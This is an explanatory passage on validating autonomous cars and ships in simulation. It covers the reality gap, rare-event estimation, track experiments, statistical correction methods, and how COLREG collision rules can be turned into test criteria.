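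The simulator can also fail to make some dangerous situations more common. To estimate whether a manoeuvre would cause a crash, the program uses a model of human driving in place of the car under test. If the car has a weakness that people do not share, the estimate misses the danger, and the situation remains as rare as it is in ordinary traffic. Autoware's needless stops in the middle of left turns are a weakness of this kind, and the tests presumably revealed them because they were common. A rare fault of the same kind in a much safer car could easily go undetected.

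The Autoware result is not a demanding test of the method either. Autoware crashed about once every 332 miles, so counting crashes in ordinary traffic would give a relative error of 10 per cent after about 33,000 simulated miles. At the human crash rate, the same precision would take about 33 million miles. The method is most needed for cars at least as safe as human drivers, and the published assessment does not yet include such a car.

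*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling for systems that can fail in several unrelated ways. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that included people from industry, reports that practitioners already use methods such as subset simulation and consider the large number of variables in a scenario a key limitation.

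### How the answer depends on the traffic model

All these methods estimate the probability of failure under the traffic model, so even with perfect simulated sensors and vehicles, their accuracy depends on how well the model reproduces the real frequencies of the situations in which the car fails. Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that its estimate matches, on average, the one from ordinary traffic in the same simulator. That estimate can still be wrong for real traffic.

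The car in the earlier example has only one fault, which is that it hits 2 per cent of red-light runners. The traffic model includes one such driver in every 20,000 runs, so the simulation gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per run, with a statistical error of 10 per cent. If red-light runners really appear once in 5,000 runs' worth of driving, the true probability is 4 × 10⁻⁶. A hundred times as many runs would reduce the statistical error to 1 per cent, but the estimate would still be four times too low.

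A model can fit ordinary driving well and still be badly wrong about extremes. Suppose a car fails whenever the driver ahead brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, and drivers' accelerations follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the probability of such braking is about 3 in 10 million. Raising the standard deviation by 10 per cent, to 1.32, makes that probability nearly ten times as high, but an error of that size would hardly show in a comparison of everyday driving. Real braking also may not follow a bell curve. Testers could fit the tail separately with extreme value theory, as researchers do with near misses, but the result would depend heavily on the tail's estimated shape.

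The recordings contain too few extremes to settle the matter. The Michigan cut-in scenario came from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. By the 3/*p* rule, a kind of cut-in that never appears among them could still make up as many as one in 3,900 cut-ins. If the traffic model gives that kind a probability of zero, importance sampling cannot correct the error. However often testers simulate it, *p*/*q* will be zero, so the crashes it causes will add nothing to the estimate.

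Adjusting the traffic model to match human crashes helps only with situations where people crash. Hardly anyone crashes because a construction worker is holding a stop sign, so crash records contain almost no information about how often drivers encounter one who is. A self-driving car might fail in that situation every time. Two traffic models could therefore match the human crash rate equally well but give very different crash rates for the car. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes.

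Testers can at least check how much their estimate depends on the assumed frequency. In the red-light example, changing that frequency from one in 20,000 to one in 5,000 changes each weight from 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. Testers can recalculate the failure probability from their existing runs and report a range covering every frequency they consider plausible. Comparisons between two versions of the software are also more reliable than the absolute figures. If both versions fail only with red-light runners, an error in the assumed frequency of those drivers changes both estimates by the same factor and leaves their ratio correct. The ratio becomes unreliable if the new version fails in different situations from the old one.

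## When a simulated result holds in the real world

A simulator can include the right number of red-light runners and still give the wrong crash rate, because the simulated car may hit a driver whom the real car would avoid, or the reverse. Testers therefore need to know how often simulated results match what happens on the road, and in which situations they don't.

### Fidelity, realism and validity

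*Fidelity* is how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the real thing. A tyre model might predict braking distances on dry asphalt to within 1 per cent but not cover ice at all. *Realism* is a looser term for how much a simulation resembles reality, such as whether people could mistake its images for photographs. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish fidelity from realism, and note that researchers use such terms inconsistently. *Validity* is whether a simulation supports a particular claim. For example, a simulation is valid for the claim that a car stops for pedestrians if the simulated car stops in the same cases as the real one.

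A simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong result. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs to build a photorealistic copy of part of a Californian test track, including the bumps and cracks in the road. In one test, the simulated car came no closer than 5.85 metres to a pedestrian who hesitated while crossing. When the researchers repeated the test with a real car and a dummy, the car came within 1.94 metres, measured from its centre, which they counted as unsafe. They attributed this to the planning software, so more realistic images would probably not have corrected the simulated result.

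Some claims can be tested without simulating camera images. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) studied which perception errors make a car more likely to crash at a junction without traffic lights. They altered the information that perception software passes to the planner, for example by removing a vehicle, inventing one or delivering the information late, rather than simulating a dirty lens or a faulty camera. They ran 8,695 simulations without errors and 9,661 with them. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind areas, delays and an error they call angular drift all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Another error, linear drift, brought the car closer to other vehicles without significantly raising the odds.

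This study starts from the errors that an insect on the lens might cause, so a photorealistic insect would have added nothing. The study does not estimate how often those errors occur, and its results still depend on the simulated vehicles braking and reacting as real ones would.

### The same tests in a simulator and on a track

Fremont and colleagues' experiment is a good example of how to check a simulator. A car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, paused and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before pausing and how long they paused. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. (The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.)

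They simulated 1,294 combinations of the three values, and about 2 per cent were unsafe. They chose seven combinations to test on the track. Two were unsafe, three were safe but had unsafe neighbouring combinations, and two were safe and had only safe neighbouring combinations. A Lincoln car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, then made 23 runs with a dummy mounted on a motorised platform.

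| Combination | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe, first | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe, second | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal, first | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal, second | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal, third | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
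| Safe, first | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe, second | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the 8 runs that the simulation predicted would be unsafe, 5 were, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 it predicted would be safe, 14 were. The simulated and real results therefore agreed in 19 of 23 runs, or 83 per cent. If the runs were independent and the simulation had no predictive value, a result this good would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The simulation helped the researchers find dangerous versions of the scenario.

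The evidence that the remaining versions are safe is much weaker. Of 15 track runs of combinations that had passed in simulation, one was unsafe, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 32 per cent. If the observed rates held for all 1,294 combinations, about 16 of the 26 that failed in simulation would be unsafe on the track, along with about 85 of the 1,268 that passed. Most of the unsafe combinations would therefore be ones that had passed, because when nearly everything passes, even a small error rate among the passes can matter more than a large one among the failures. This estimate probably overstates the problem, since the one wrongly passed combination came from the marginal group.

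Some of the disagreement came from the dummy's platform, which could not start itself at the right moment, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues worked out the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. The real and simulated paths overlapped a good deal, but their largest deviations were still about 5 to 11, on a measure that combines metres and seconds. Repeated simulations of the same run deviated from one another by about 1 to 4, even with identical settings.

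The experiment covered one scenario with one old version of Apollo, and it took a lot of labor. Eight people spent half a day setting up and another half-day on about 25 runs. At that pace, driving each of the 1,294 combinations once would take about 26 full days.

### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator that is easier than reality creates *false confidence*, because the system passes tests it would fail on the road. One that is harder creates *false alarms*, and engineers waste time on faults that the real car does not have. The track runs included one case of false confidence and three false alarms. The difference matters because false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road, but the overall agreement rate of 83 per cent counts both errors the same way.

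Testers can reduce false confidence by requiring a larger margin in simulation, but this produces more false alarms. To reject the combination that produced the 1.94-metre near miss, Fremont and colleagues would have had to require a simulated distance of more than 5.85 metres. Only one of the seven combinations would have passed. That limit would have eliminated the one run of false confidence but raised the number of false alarms from 3 runs to 15. A stricter limit is a poor substitute for a better simulator when the errors are this large.

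For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish both kinds of disagreement and report cases near the pass mark separately from routine ones. A simulator could reach 99 per cent agreement simply because most test cases were so easy that any car would pass them in any simulator.

### Where the differences come from

Simulated sensors are an obvious source of error. A simulated laser scanner may return fewer points from a pedestrian than a real scanner would, and a simulated camera image may lack the glare and noise of a real one. People are poor judges of which differences matter, because a neural network can react quite differently to two images that look the same to a person. In the track experiment, the collision happened after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Of the other five unsafe runs, four involved planning errors and one involved a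 wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

Simulated road users can also react differently from real ones. If simulated drivers always leave a safe gap and watch the road, a car that brakes hard for no reason will seem harmless, but on a real road another driver may hit it from behind. Fremont and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this kind of error, because the pedestrian followed a fixed path both in the simulator and on the track.

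Errors in simulated vehicle physics change where the car ends up after a given command. The simulated Lincoln turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model driving slightly uphill. These errors are easier to find than errors in simulated human behaviour, because engineers can repeat the same steering command as often as they like and measure the car's response.

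Timing errors are easy to overlook. Apollo ran on different computers in the simulator and in the car, and a slower computer delays every decision. At 30 miles per hour, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 1.3 metres to the stopping distance. That is enough to cause a collision if the car would otherwise have stopped with 1 metre to spare, but not if it had 10 metres to spare.

To find out which errors matter most, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small model car with a real camera and depth sensor. It had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles on indoor tracks, using either an end-to-end driving system or one with separate modules. The researchers ran hundreds of tests in four matched settings:

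- The car, its sensors and the track were all simulated.
- The real car drove on the real track, but the driving system received simulated sensor data.
- The real car drove with its real sensors, and software added virtual obstacles to the sensor data.
- The real car drove among real obstacles, with no simulation.

Cameras in the room tracked the car 100 times a second so that the virtual view matched its real position. In these tests, errors in the sensor data changed the car's driving more than errors in how the simulated car moved. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data reproduced the real failures best. Engineers can therefore test a dangerous encounter fairly realistically without putting a real obstacle in the car's way.

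The ranking may be different for full-size cars. A model car in a room is slow and light, so tyre grip and weight transfer probably matter less than they would on a motorway. The obstacles stood still, which rules out errors in other road users' reactions. The driving software also ran on the same workstation in every setting to keep delays comparable, which mostly excluded timing errors.

Engineers can measure how a simulated pedestrian differs from a real one, but they can't make that comparison for a hazard that nobody put into the simulator, such as flood water.

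### When simulators disagree with one another

Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which simulators testing the same driver-assistance system gave results that differed from one another and from reality. When simulators give conflicting results for a case, at least one must be wrong. Testers can easily check for these conflicts and use them as a warning sign when choosing which cases to try on a track.

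Some researchers combine simulators. The digital siblings method merges the predictions of several simulators, and MultiSim searches for failures across more than one. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the benefits reported so far do not show that when simulators agree with each other, they also agree with reality.

Suppose two simulators each miss 10 per cent of real failures. If they miss them independently, only 1 per cent of failures are missed by both. But if both represent rain in the same simplified way, they may miss the same failures, in which case the second simulator adds nothing. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in separately written programs, which failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. If both simulators leave out floods, neither can show the crashes that floods cause, even when their results match.

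### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues' mapping, from October 2026, covers 235 peer-reviewed studies on the reality gap in tests of automated driving, selected from 4,195 publications. In 179 of the 235 studies (76 per cent), researchers try to reduce the gap. In the other 56, they only measure it.

The mapping groups the most relevant measurements into four families: what the sensors and perception software produce, how the system drives, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Sensor and perception measurements are the most common, appearing in 107 studies. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes.

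This imbalance matters because a better image helps a tester only if it makes the test result more accurate. To show that it does, a study has to trace how a difference in the image changes the car's behaviour, and how that in turn changes the test result. A study that measures only images cannot do this, and neither can one that reports image quality and collision rates without showing that one affects the other. The mapping does not establish how many studies traced the full connection.

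Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that fixing one difference between a simulator and the real world does not establish that simulated and real verdicts agree. A team might perfect its simulated laser scanner while its simulated drivers still react unrealistically. Fixing one error might even make the verdicts less accurate, if that error had been offsetting another. For example, a simulated car might detect pedestrians later than the real car would and brake harder than the real car could. Correcting only the late detection would make the simulated car look safer than the real one.

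The mapping leaves out unpublished work by companies, which may have far more paired data than universities. But outsiders cannot use unpublished data to judge a simulator, and 80 per cent of the published studies also report no public code, data or other material.

### Ten billion clean miles

Suppose a company simulates ten billion miles without a crash, close to the 10 to 11 billion in the claim that Sifakis dismissed. By the 3/*p* rule, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate in its simulator is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, about 1/36 of the rate of road deaths with human drivers.

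The real crash rate has two parts:

real rate = rate from hazards in the simulator + rate from hazards missing from it.

The ten billion miles put a limit on only the first part, and only if the simulator is valid for those hazards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator contains no deep water, and that the real car meets deep water on a fast road once in 50 million miles and drives into it every time. This hazard alone causes 2 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile, nearly 70 times the company's limit. Simulating a hundred billion miles would lower the limit to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ but would not change the real rate. The company would need to drive about 150 million real miles without a crash to rule out an unknown hazard this common.

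Imperfect modelling weakens a simulated result less than a missing hazard does. If every kind of real failure had at least a 50 per cent chance of also occurring in the simulator, the limit on the real crash rate would be twice the simulated one, at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, which is still very low. But if half the kinds of failure always occurred in the simulator and the other half never did, the simulation would put no limit on how often the second half occur. A simulator can therefore reproduce most failures and still give no useful limit on the crash rate.

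The number of simulated miles can also be misleading. A company might reach ten billion miles by simulating the same million recorded miles 10,000 times. If the car and the traffic do the same thing each time, the repeats add no information, and the evidence can't support an upper limit lower than 3 crashes per million miles. Varying the traffic helps, but the runs still share any errors in the simulator, so they are not independent evidence about real roads.

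### An elephant on the road

In most simulators, someone has to build a hazard before a car can encounter it. A *world model* is a neural network trained to generate what sensors would record as a scene develops. Waymo announced one, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It produces data for several kinds of sensor and lets engineers control the scene. It can simulate an elephant on the road, for example.

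This greatly expands what a simulator can contain and makes searches for failures more useful. Engineers can now test how a car responds to an elephant without a team of artists and programmers to build the scene. If the simulated car drives straight at the elephant, that behavior is worth investigating.

Turning such runs into a failure rate is much harder. An engineer chooses how often the elephant appears in the simulator, and driving records can hardly supply the real frequency. If Waymo's cars met no elephants in their first 271.3 million driverless miles, the 3/*p* rule shows only that elephants appear less than about once in 90 million miles. Common sense suggests a far lower rate for American cities, but it is little help with more plausible hazards, such as a mattress in the fast lane at night.

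The elephant's behaviour is uncertain too. In a conventional simulator, a programmer writes rules for how fast an elephant walks and whether it runs from a car horn, and a zoologist can check them. In a learned simulator, the behaviour comes from patterns in the training data, which may include elephants filmed in very different places. Nobody can inspect the network and find the rule for what an elephant does when a car brakes in front of it.

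Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a learned simulator may match a recorded drive and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path, so comparing the two is only a first check. They suggest also checking whether scenes stay correct from new viewpoints, whether other road users react properly, whether objects stay consistent over time, and whether the sensors agree. An elephant that walks behind a lorry should be the same size when it reappears, and the camera and laser scanner should show it in the same place. These checks can expose a bad simulation, but they cannot show that a consistent elephant behaves like a real one.

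A more demanding test would use rare hazards that have been recorded. Engineers could leave every recording of a loose horse out of the training data, use the model to generate horses, and compare them with the recordings. Waymo could also run its recalled software through generated floods and closed freeway lanes to see whether the simulated cars make the same mistakes as the real ones. If they do not, there is little reason to trust an error-free result with the elephant. Matching mistakes would mean the model had passed a serious test, though only on failures that engineers already knew about.

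Recordings for such a check must not have been used to train the simulator or the driving system. Otherwise, the check could miss gaps that the two share. For example, if a kind of road user is missing from the training data, the car may be unable to recognise it and the simulator may never generate it unprompted.

### Checking one claim at a time

A simulator does not have to match reality in every respect. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that engineers should decide what a simulation is for and then collect evidence that it works for that use.

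A team looking for faults can tolerate many false alarms, since at worst a false alarm wastes a day on the track. For this purpose, the 5 real failures in 8 runs that Fremont and colleagues obtained are a very good result. To find out which of two software versions brakes earlier, a team needs the simulator's errors to affect both versions in the same way. To support a release, it needs evidence that false confidence is rare, which is the hardest of these requirements to meet.

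Official testing schemes already work partly in this way. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, combines checks on the simulation model with physical tests. Its virtual-testing procedure allows idealised perception, in which the driving software receives correct information about its surroundings. Such tests can support a claim about how a car responds to something it has detected, but not a claim that the car will detect it. In its guidelines, the UN body that writes vehicle regulations recommends comparing virtual with physical tests, and asks developers to justify any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions they compared.

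According to 肖, Caocao Mobility, the Chinese company that Sifakis advises, will start with passengers getting in and out of its robotaxis, and will check simulations of the stopping place, the passengers' route and the car's behaviour against tests with real cars. This is a sensible place to start because pick-ups happen on every trip, so real examples are easy to collect. But agreement between simulated and real pick-ups would be weak evidence that the same simulator is right about a lorry shedding its load at 60 mph.

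The evidence can also go out of date. A new sensor, a retrained network or a change to the simulator may alter how well simulated results match real ones, so the team must check which earlier comparisons still apply.

### Putting a limit on the gap

If engineers knew the largest possible difference between a simulated run and the matching real one, they could allow for it. A car that stays 6 metres from a pedestrian in simulation would stay at least 4 metres away in reality if the error could never exceed 2 metres. Fremont and colleagues measured deviation in a way that supports this kind of argument, but they found deviations of 5 to 11 metres or seconds. Their safest simulated run cleared the 2.5-metre limit by only 3.45 metres, so they concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

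A recent method estimates a separate limit for each situation. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, began with a control program for a small wheeled robot. Its designers had allowed for errors in their model of the robot, but not for random variation. In a more detailed simulator that included such variation, 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point ended in a collision. The new method works as follows:

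1. Choose a set of states that covers everything the robot might do, such as its position and heading. For each state and command, run the detailed simulator many times and average the results.
2. Compare each average with the prediction of a simple mathematical model, and fit a smooth function that is at least as large as every difference.
3. Raise this limit to allow for the states in between and for the limited number of runs.
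4. Design a control program that meets its requirement as long as the model's errors stay within the limit.

The limit then holds with a stated probability, which is better than assuming that the simple model is correct. However, it applies to the gap between the simple model and the detailed simulator, and Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality. Applying the method to the gap between a simulator and a real car would require running the real car repeatedly from every chosen state.

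The number of states would become unmanageable as other vehicles were added. Three numbers describe the robot's position and heading, and 20 values of each give 8,000 states. A junction with four other vehicles, each described by four more numbers, would have about 5 × 10²⁴ states. The method also assumes that results change smoothly between neighbouring states, and Autoware's roundabout fault did not fit that assumption.

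Lambertenghi and colleagues mention another option, conformal prediction, which needs only a set of paired runs. If engineers measure the gap in 99 pairs, the gap in the next case has at least a 99 per cent chance of being no larger than the largest they measured, provided that all 100 cases come from the same mixture of situations. The method is simple and makes few assumptions, but a limit with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong would take 999,999 pairs. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture as a whole, so if floods make up less than 1 per cent of cases, a 99 per cent limit can hold even though the simulator is badly wrong about every flood.

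### Correcting simulated results with a few real tests

Testers can estimate a simulation's error and subtract it instead of limiting it. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA do this by running some tests both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car stops an average of 4.0 metres short of an obstacle in 100 real tests. In simulations of the same 100 tests, the average is 5.0 metres, so the simulator is 1 metre too generous. In 10,000 further simulations, the average is 4.6 metres. The simplest version of the correction gives

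4.6 − (5.0 − 4.0) = 3.6 metres.

The estimate is lower than the 4.0 metres in the real tests because the simulations show that those 100 tests were slightly easier than usual. The full method multiplies the simulated results by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the real and simulated results. With *n* paired tests and *k* further simulations, the variance of the estimate is

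1 − ρ² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)

times what it would be with the real tests alone. If ρ is 0.9 in the example, this is about 0.2, so the 100 paired tests are worth about 500 real tests without simulation. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth only about 133. If ρ is zero, the simulations add nothing, but they do no harm either, because the best factor is then zero.

This method is attractive for measurements that vary in every run, such as stopping distance. Luo and colleagues report that it greatly reduced the number of real tests needed for both automated driving and a four-legged robot. However, the paired tests have to be a fair sample of the conditions in service, and the seven combinations chosen for the Californian track were not.

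Luo and colleagues say that measuring rare extremes is also critical but is not the focus of their method. The formula shows how hard it would be to use the method for that. When real and simulated crashes are equally rare, ρ is roughly the share of real crashes that also occur in the simulation of the same drive. If that share is a half, ρ² is 0.25, and the simulator saves at most a quarter of the real driving. Measuring the human death rate to within 20 per cent would then take about 6.6 billion real miles instead of 8.8 billion. If 90 per cent of the crashes matched, it would still take about 1.7 billion.

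The method fails if the paired tests contain no real-world crashes, because the measured correlation and the estimated crash rate are then both zero, whatever happened in the simulations.

Engineers can check a simulation against a real event only if the event has happened, so they have the fewest checks for the rarest situations, where a simulator is most useful. In 271 million miles, a fleet would encounter a situation that arises once in a million miles about 271 times. It would encounter one that arises once in 100 million miles about three times, and one that arises once in a billion miles probably not at all.

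Engineers can stage some of the missing cases, as Fremont and colleagues did with their hesitating pedestrian. But a dummy on a motorised platform doesn't jump back when a car keeps coming, and a day of track testing allows about two dozen runs of one scenario.

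## Testing autonomous ships

Staged tests take even longer at sea than on a test track. If two ships travelling at 12 knots both start 3 nautical miles from where their courses cross, one run lasts 15 minutes, and the crews then have to sail back to the start. Ships also vary far more than cars do. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (Sun, Zhao and Fu, 2026) reports that in a small part of the Singapore Strait, the median length was 95 metres for northbound ships and 183 metres for southbound ones. A collision avoidance program that turns a shorter ship in time might turn a longer one too late, so a good result with one ship is weak evidence that the program will work on another.

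No fleet has a record that could make up for this. Few commercial ships sail without a crew or under remote control, although trials are expanding, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

### Counting collisions per ship-year

Ship accident rates usually count accidents per ship-year (one ship in service for one year). The rate depends on the kind of ship, the waters and how minor a bump counts as a collision. Suppose conventional ships of the relevant kind have one collision per 100 ship-years. By the 3/*p* rule, autonomous ships would need 300 ship-years without a collision to support a claim that they are at least as safe, which would take ten ships 30 years. One collision during that time would raise the total needed to about 474 ship-years. If the conventional rate were one collision per 1,000 ship-years, ten ships would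 need 300 years without a collision.

A ship-year is also a crude unit of exposure. A harbour ferry can meet more traffic in a day than a bulk carrier meets in a week crossing the Pacific. Counting encounters is better, and makes the result easier to compare with a simulation. If the ships in the example each had 1,000 encounters a year that called for a decision, one collision per 100 ship-years would equal one per 100,000 encounters, and the rule would require 300,000 encounters without a collision.

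Simulators could run that many encounters. At 20 minutes each, 300,000 encounters would take 100,000 hours in real time, but ten simulators each running 100 times faster would finish in a little over four days. Simple models of ships can run that fast, at least when they leave out camera and radar images. Computing time is therefore less of an obstacle than it is for cars. It is harder to decide which encounters to simulate and what counts as a pass.

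### When a ship must stop holding its course

The obvious pass mark is distance. Navigators use the *closest point of approach*, where two ships would be nearest if both kept their present course and speed. If **r** is the position of the other ship relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the time until that point is

*t* = −(**r** · **v**)/|**v**|²,

and the distance there is |**r** + **v***t*|. Take ship A heading north at 12 knots and ship B heading east at 12 knots. A is 3 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, and B is 3.5 miles from it. The formula gives a closest approach of 0.35 nautical miles in about 16 minutes.

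But a ship can keep its distance and still break the COLREG. These rules date from 1972, and their drafters wrote them for experienced people. A ship must act to avoid a collision "in ample time" and with regard for "good seamanship", but the rules don't define either phrase in minutes or miles.

Rule 17 shows the difficulty best. Move B half a mile closer, so that both ships are 3 miles from the crossing point and will collide in 15 minutes. B has A on its starboard side, so B must give way. A is the *stand-on ship*, and its duties change as the ships approach:

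1. At first, A must keep its course and speed.
2. Once it becomes apparent that B is not taking appropriate action, A may manoeuvre.
3. Once the ships are so close that B can no longer prevent the collision alone, A must do whatever will best help to avoid it.

The first duty makes sense because B will probably turn to starboard to pass behind A. If A slows down at the same time, it stays in the water that B is turning towards.

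When the third duty begins depends on how quickly B can get clear. If B needs 3 minutes, A must act when the ships are about 0.85 nautical miles apart. If B is a loaded tanker that needs 6 minutes, the distance is 1.7 miles. The software on A therefore has to estimate how quickly an unfamiliar ship can turn. It also has to account for how long A itself needs to get clear. If A needs 4 minutes and B needs only 3, A should act early, as it is permitted to, because it may be too late by the time A is obliged to act.

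When A does act, under rule 17 it must avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side if circumstances allow. A port turn would take A towards B, and if B then turned to starboard late, the ships would come together faster.

To test this, someone has to turn "apparent" and "so close" into numbers. A ship that starts turning 5 minutes before the collision passes if the tester sets the limit at 3 minutes and fails if the tester sets it at 6. Neither tester has misread the rule. The verdict should also change with the hulls, even when the software and the starting positions stay the same. (In fog the question does not arise, because rule 17 applies only to ships in sight of one another. The software then has to decide whether the other ship is in sight.)

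### Three ships whose duties conflict

The main steering rules deal with two ships at a time. Add ship C to the same encounter, heading west at 12 knots, 3 miles east of the crossing point. The three pairs have these duties:

- B gives way to A, and A holds its course.
- A gives way to C, and C holds its course.
- B and C are meeting head-on, so both turn to starboard.

A must therefore hold its course for B but change it for C. C has a similar problem, since it must hold its course for A but turn for B, while B's duties do not conflict.

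Ship A could halve its speed and let the others pass ahead. But if B makes a proper 30-degree turn to starboard at the same moment, A and B come within about 0.3 nautical miles of each other, assuming both changes take effect immediately. If A instead turns 60 degrees to starboard while B and C each turn 30 degrees to starboard, all three ships stay at least 3 nautical miles apart. The large early turn is much better, but a program that checked each pair of ships separately would penalize A for not holding its course for B.

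COLREG allows for this in Rule 2, which requires navigators to take account of special circumstances and permits a departure from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A tester could drop the duty to hold course whenever a ship must also give way to another, and judge the result by distance. That works for this encounter, but it would be too lenient on a ship that had plenty of time to slow down for C after B had passed. Experienced navigators may have to judge such cases individually, but they could not review them all if a simulator produced thousands a day.

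### Standard encounters

Many developers start with the Imazu cases, a Japanese set of 22 encounters in which one, two or three other ships approach from different directions. DNV, the classification society based in Norway, has a benchmark set of 55 encounters, which the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN used in 2026. Sets like these are useful for comparing two programs because both face the same situations. But they are too small to support a claim about overall safety, and a developer who knows the set can tune a program to pass it.

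DNV also makes a tool that generates encounters. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, the tester enters the starting position, course and speed of the ship under test, the direction from which another ship should approach, that ship's relative speed, and the number of minutes until they should meet. The tool then calculates where the other ship must start. Testers can easily create hundreds of variations this way, but they still have to choose which ones, and the method does not show how often such encounters occur at sea.

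### What AIS records leave out

Tests can use real traffic recorded by AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their position, course and speed. But the records have large gaps. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and larger cargo ships, but many fishing boats, yachts and dinghies sail without it. If a ship swerves around a kayak that has no AIS, the record won't show what the ship was avoiding.

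AIS also does not record what the crews intended. Two crews may agree by radio to pass closer than usual, and their tracks will look like a near miss. Another crew may pass a ship at the same distance without noticing it. An engineer looking at the recorded positions cannot tell these cases apart, although only the second is a cause for concern.

Even a large collection of tracks contains few dangerous encounters. Sun and colleagues point out that the vast majority of AIS records show routine navigation. A method that only replays or recombines recorded encounters therefore gives testers too few of the cases they most need.

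### Making dangerous encounters from ordinary tracks

Sun and colleagues tried to fill this gap by generating ordinary tracks and then arranging them so that the ships come close. They used a year of AIS data from an area of about 3 by 2 nautical miles, with 1,094 northbound and 2,310 southbound tracks. For each route, a neural network learned to compress a track into 100 numbers and reconstruct it from them. Slightly altering those numbers at random produces a new track that resembles the recorded ones.

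The researchers took 192 generated tracks from each route. For crossing and head-on encounters, they paired every northbound track with every southbound one and shifted the timing of each pair in 30-second steps, up to five minutes either way, which gives about 774,000 combinations. They kept those that met several conditions, including that the ships came within 0.05 nautical miles of each other and that their predicted closest approach was no more than half a mile. For overtaking, they paired tracks from the same route.

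The generated tracks covered almost the same area as the real ones. The box containing them was 98.0 per cent as large as the box containing the real test tracks on one route and 99.8 per cent on the other. Much of this match comes from a final correction, which moves the generated tracks most of the way towards the average path and overall spread of the training data. Without the correction, the figures were 84.2 and 88.8 per cent. These figures describe where ships go and do not measure how many kinds of danger the encounters include.

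Several choices limit how well these encounters can train or test a navigation system. The researchers kept only tracks that followed the main flow of traffic, so before training they would have removed any ship that wandered out of its lane, an obvious source of danger. They generated each track separately, so the ships do not react to one another. A recorded ship may also have turned to avoid a third ship that is missing from the new encounter, so the generated ship can make the same turn for no reason.

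The part of each encounter used to judge collision avoidance starts only 100 seconds before the closest approach. At the median speeds in the data, a ship covers about 330 metres in that time, less than twice the length of the median southbound ship. A test of rule 17 would have to start several minutes earlier. Testers can lengthen the window, but the southbound tracks last only ten minutes.

The reported distances also overstate the gap between the hulls, because they are measured between one point on each ship. Sun and colleagues describe their examples as close but without a collision, with ships passing about 0.05 nautical miles (93 metres) apart. A 183-metre ship extends about 92 metres from its middle to its bow, so if the other ship crossed ahead at a measured distance of 93 metres, the hulls could touch.

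The researchers checked the geometry and motion of the encounters, but did not run a collision avoidance system through them. They acknowledge that these checks do not fully capture how ships interact, and plan closed-loop simulations and expert reviews. For now, the method is a promising way to produce realistic starting positions. It cannot be used to estimate how often a ship would collide, because the researchers chose the time shifts that bring the ships together.

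### From a predicted score to a verified range

Torben and colleagues argue that there are too many possible encounters for people to select the tests by hand. Their method scores each simulated run against requirements written in signal temporal logic, and uses a surrogate model called a Gaussian process to predict the scores of encounters that have not been simulated.

The aim differs slightly from that of an ordinary failure search, because the program keeps simulating until it finds a broken requirement or until its predictions are safe, at a chosen level of confidence, across the whole range of encounters under study. Suppose a ship must stay 200 metres from other ships, and the model predicts a margin of 300 metres beyond that in an untried encounter. If the standard deviation is 100 metres, subtracting two standard deviations leaves a margin of 100 metres, and the program can accept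 the prediction. If the standard deviation is 200 metres, the result is −100 metres, so the program has to simulate more encounters like that one.

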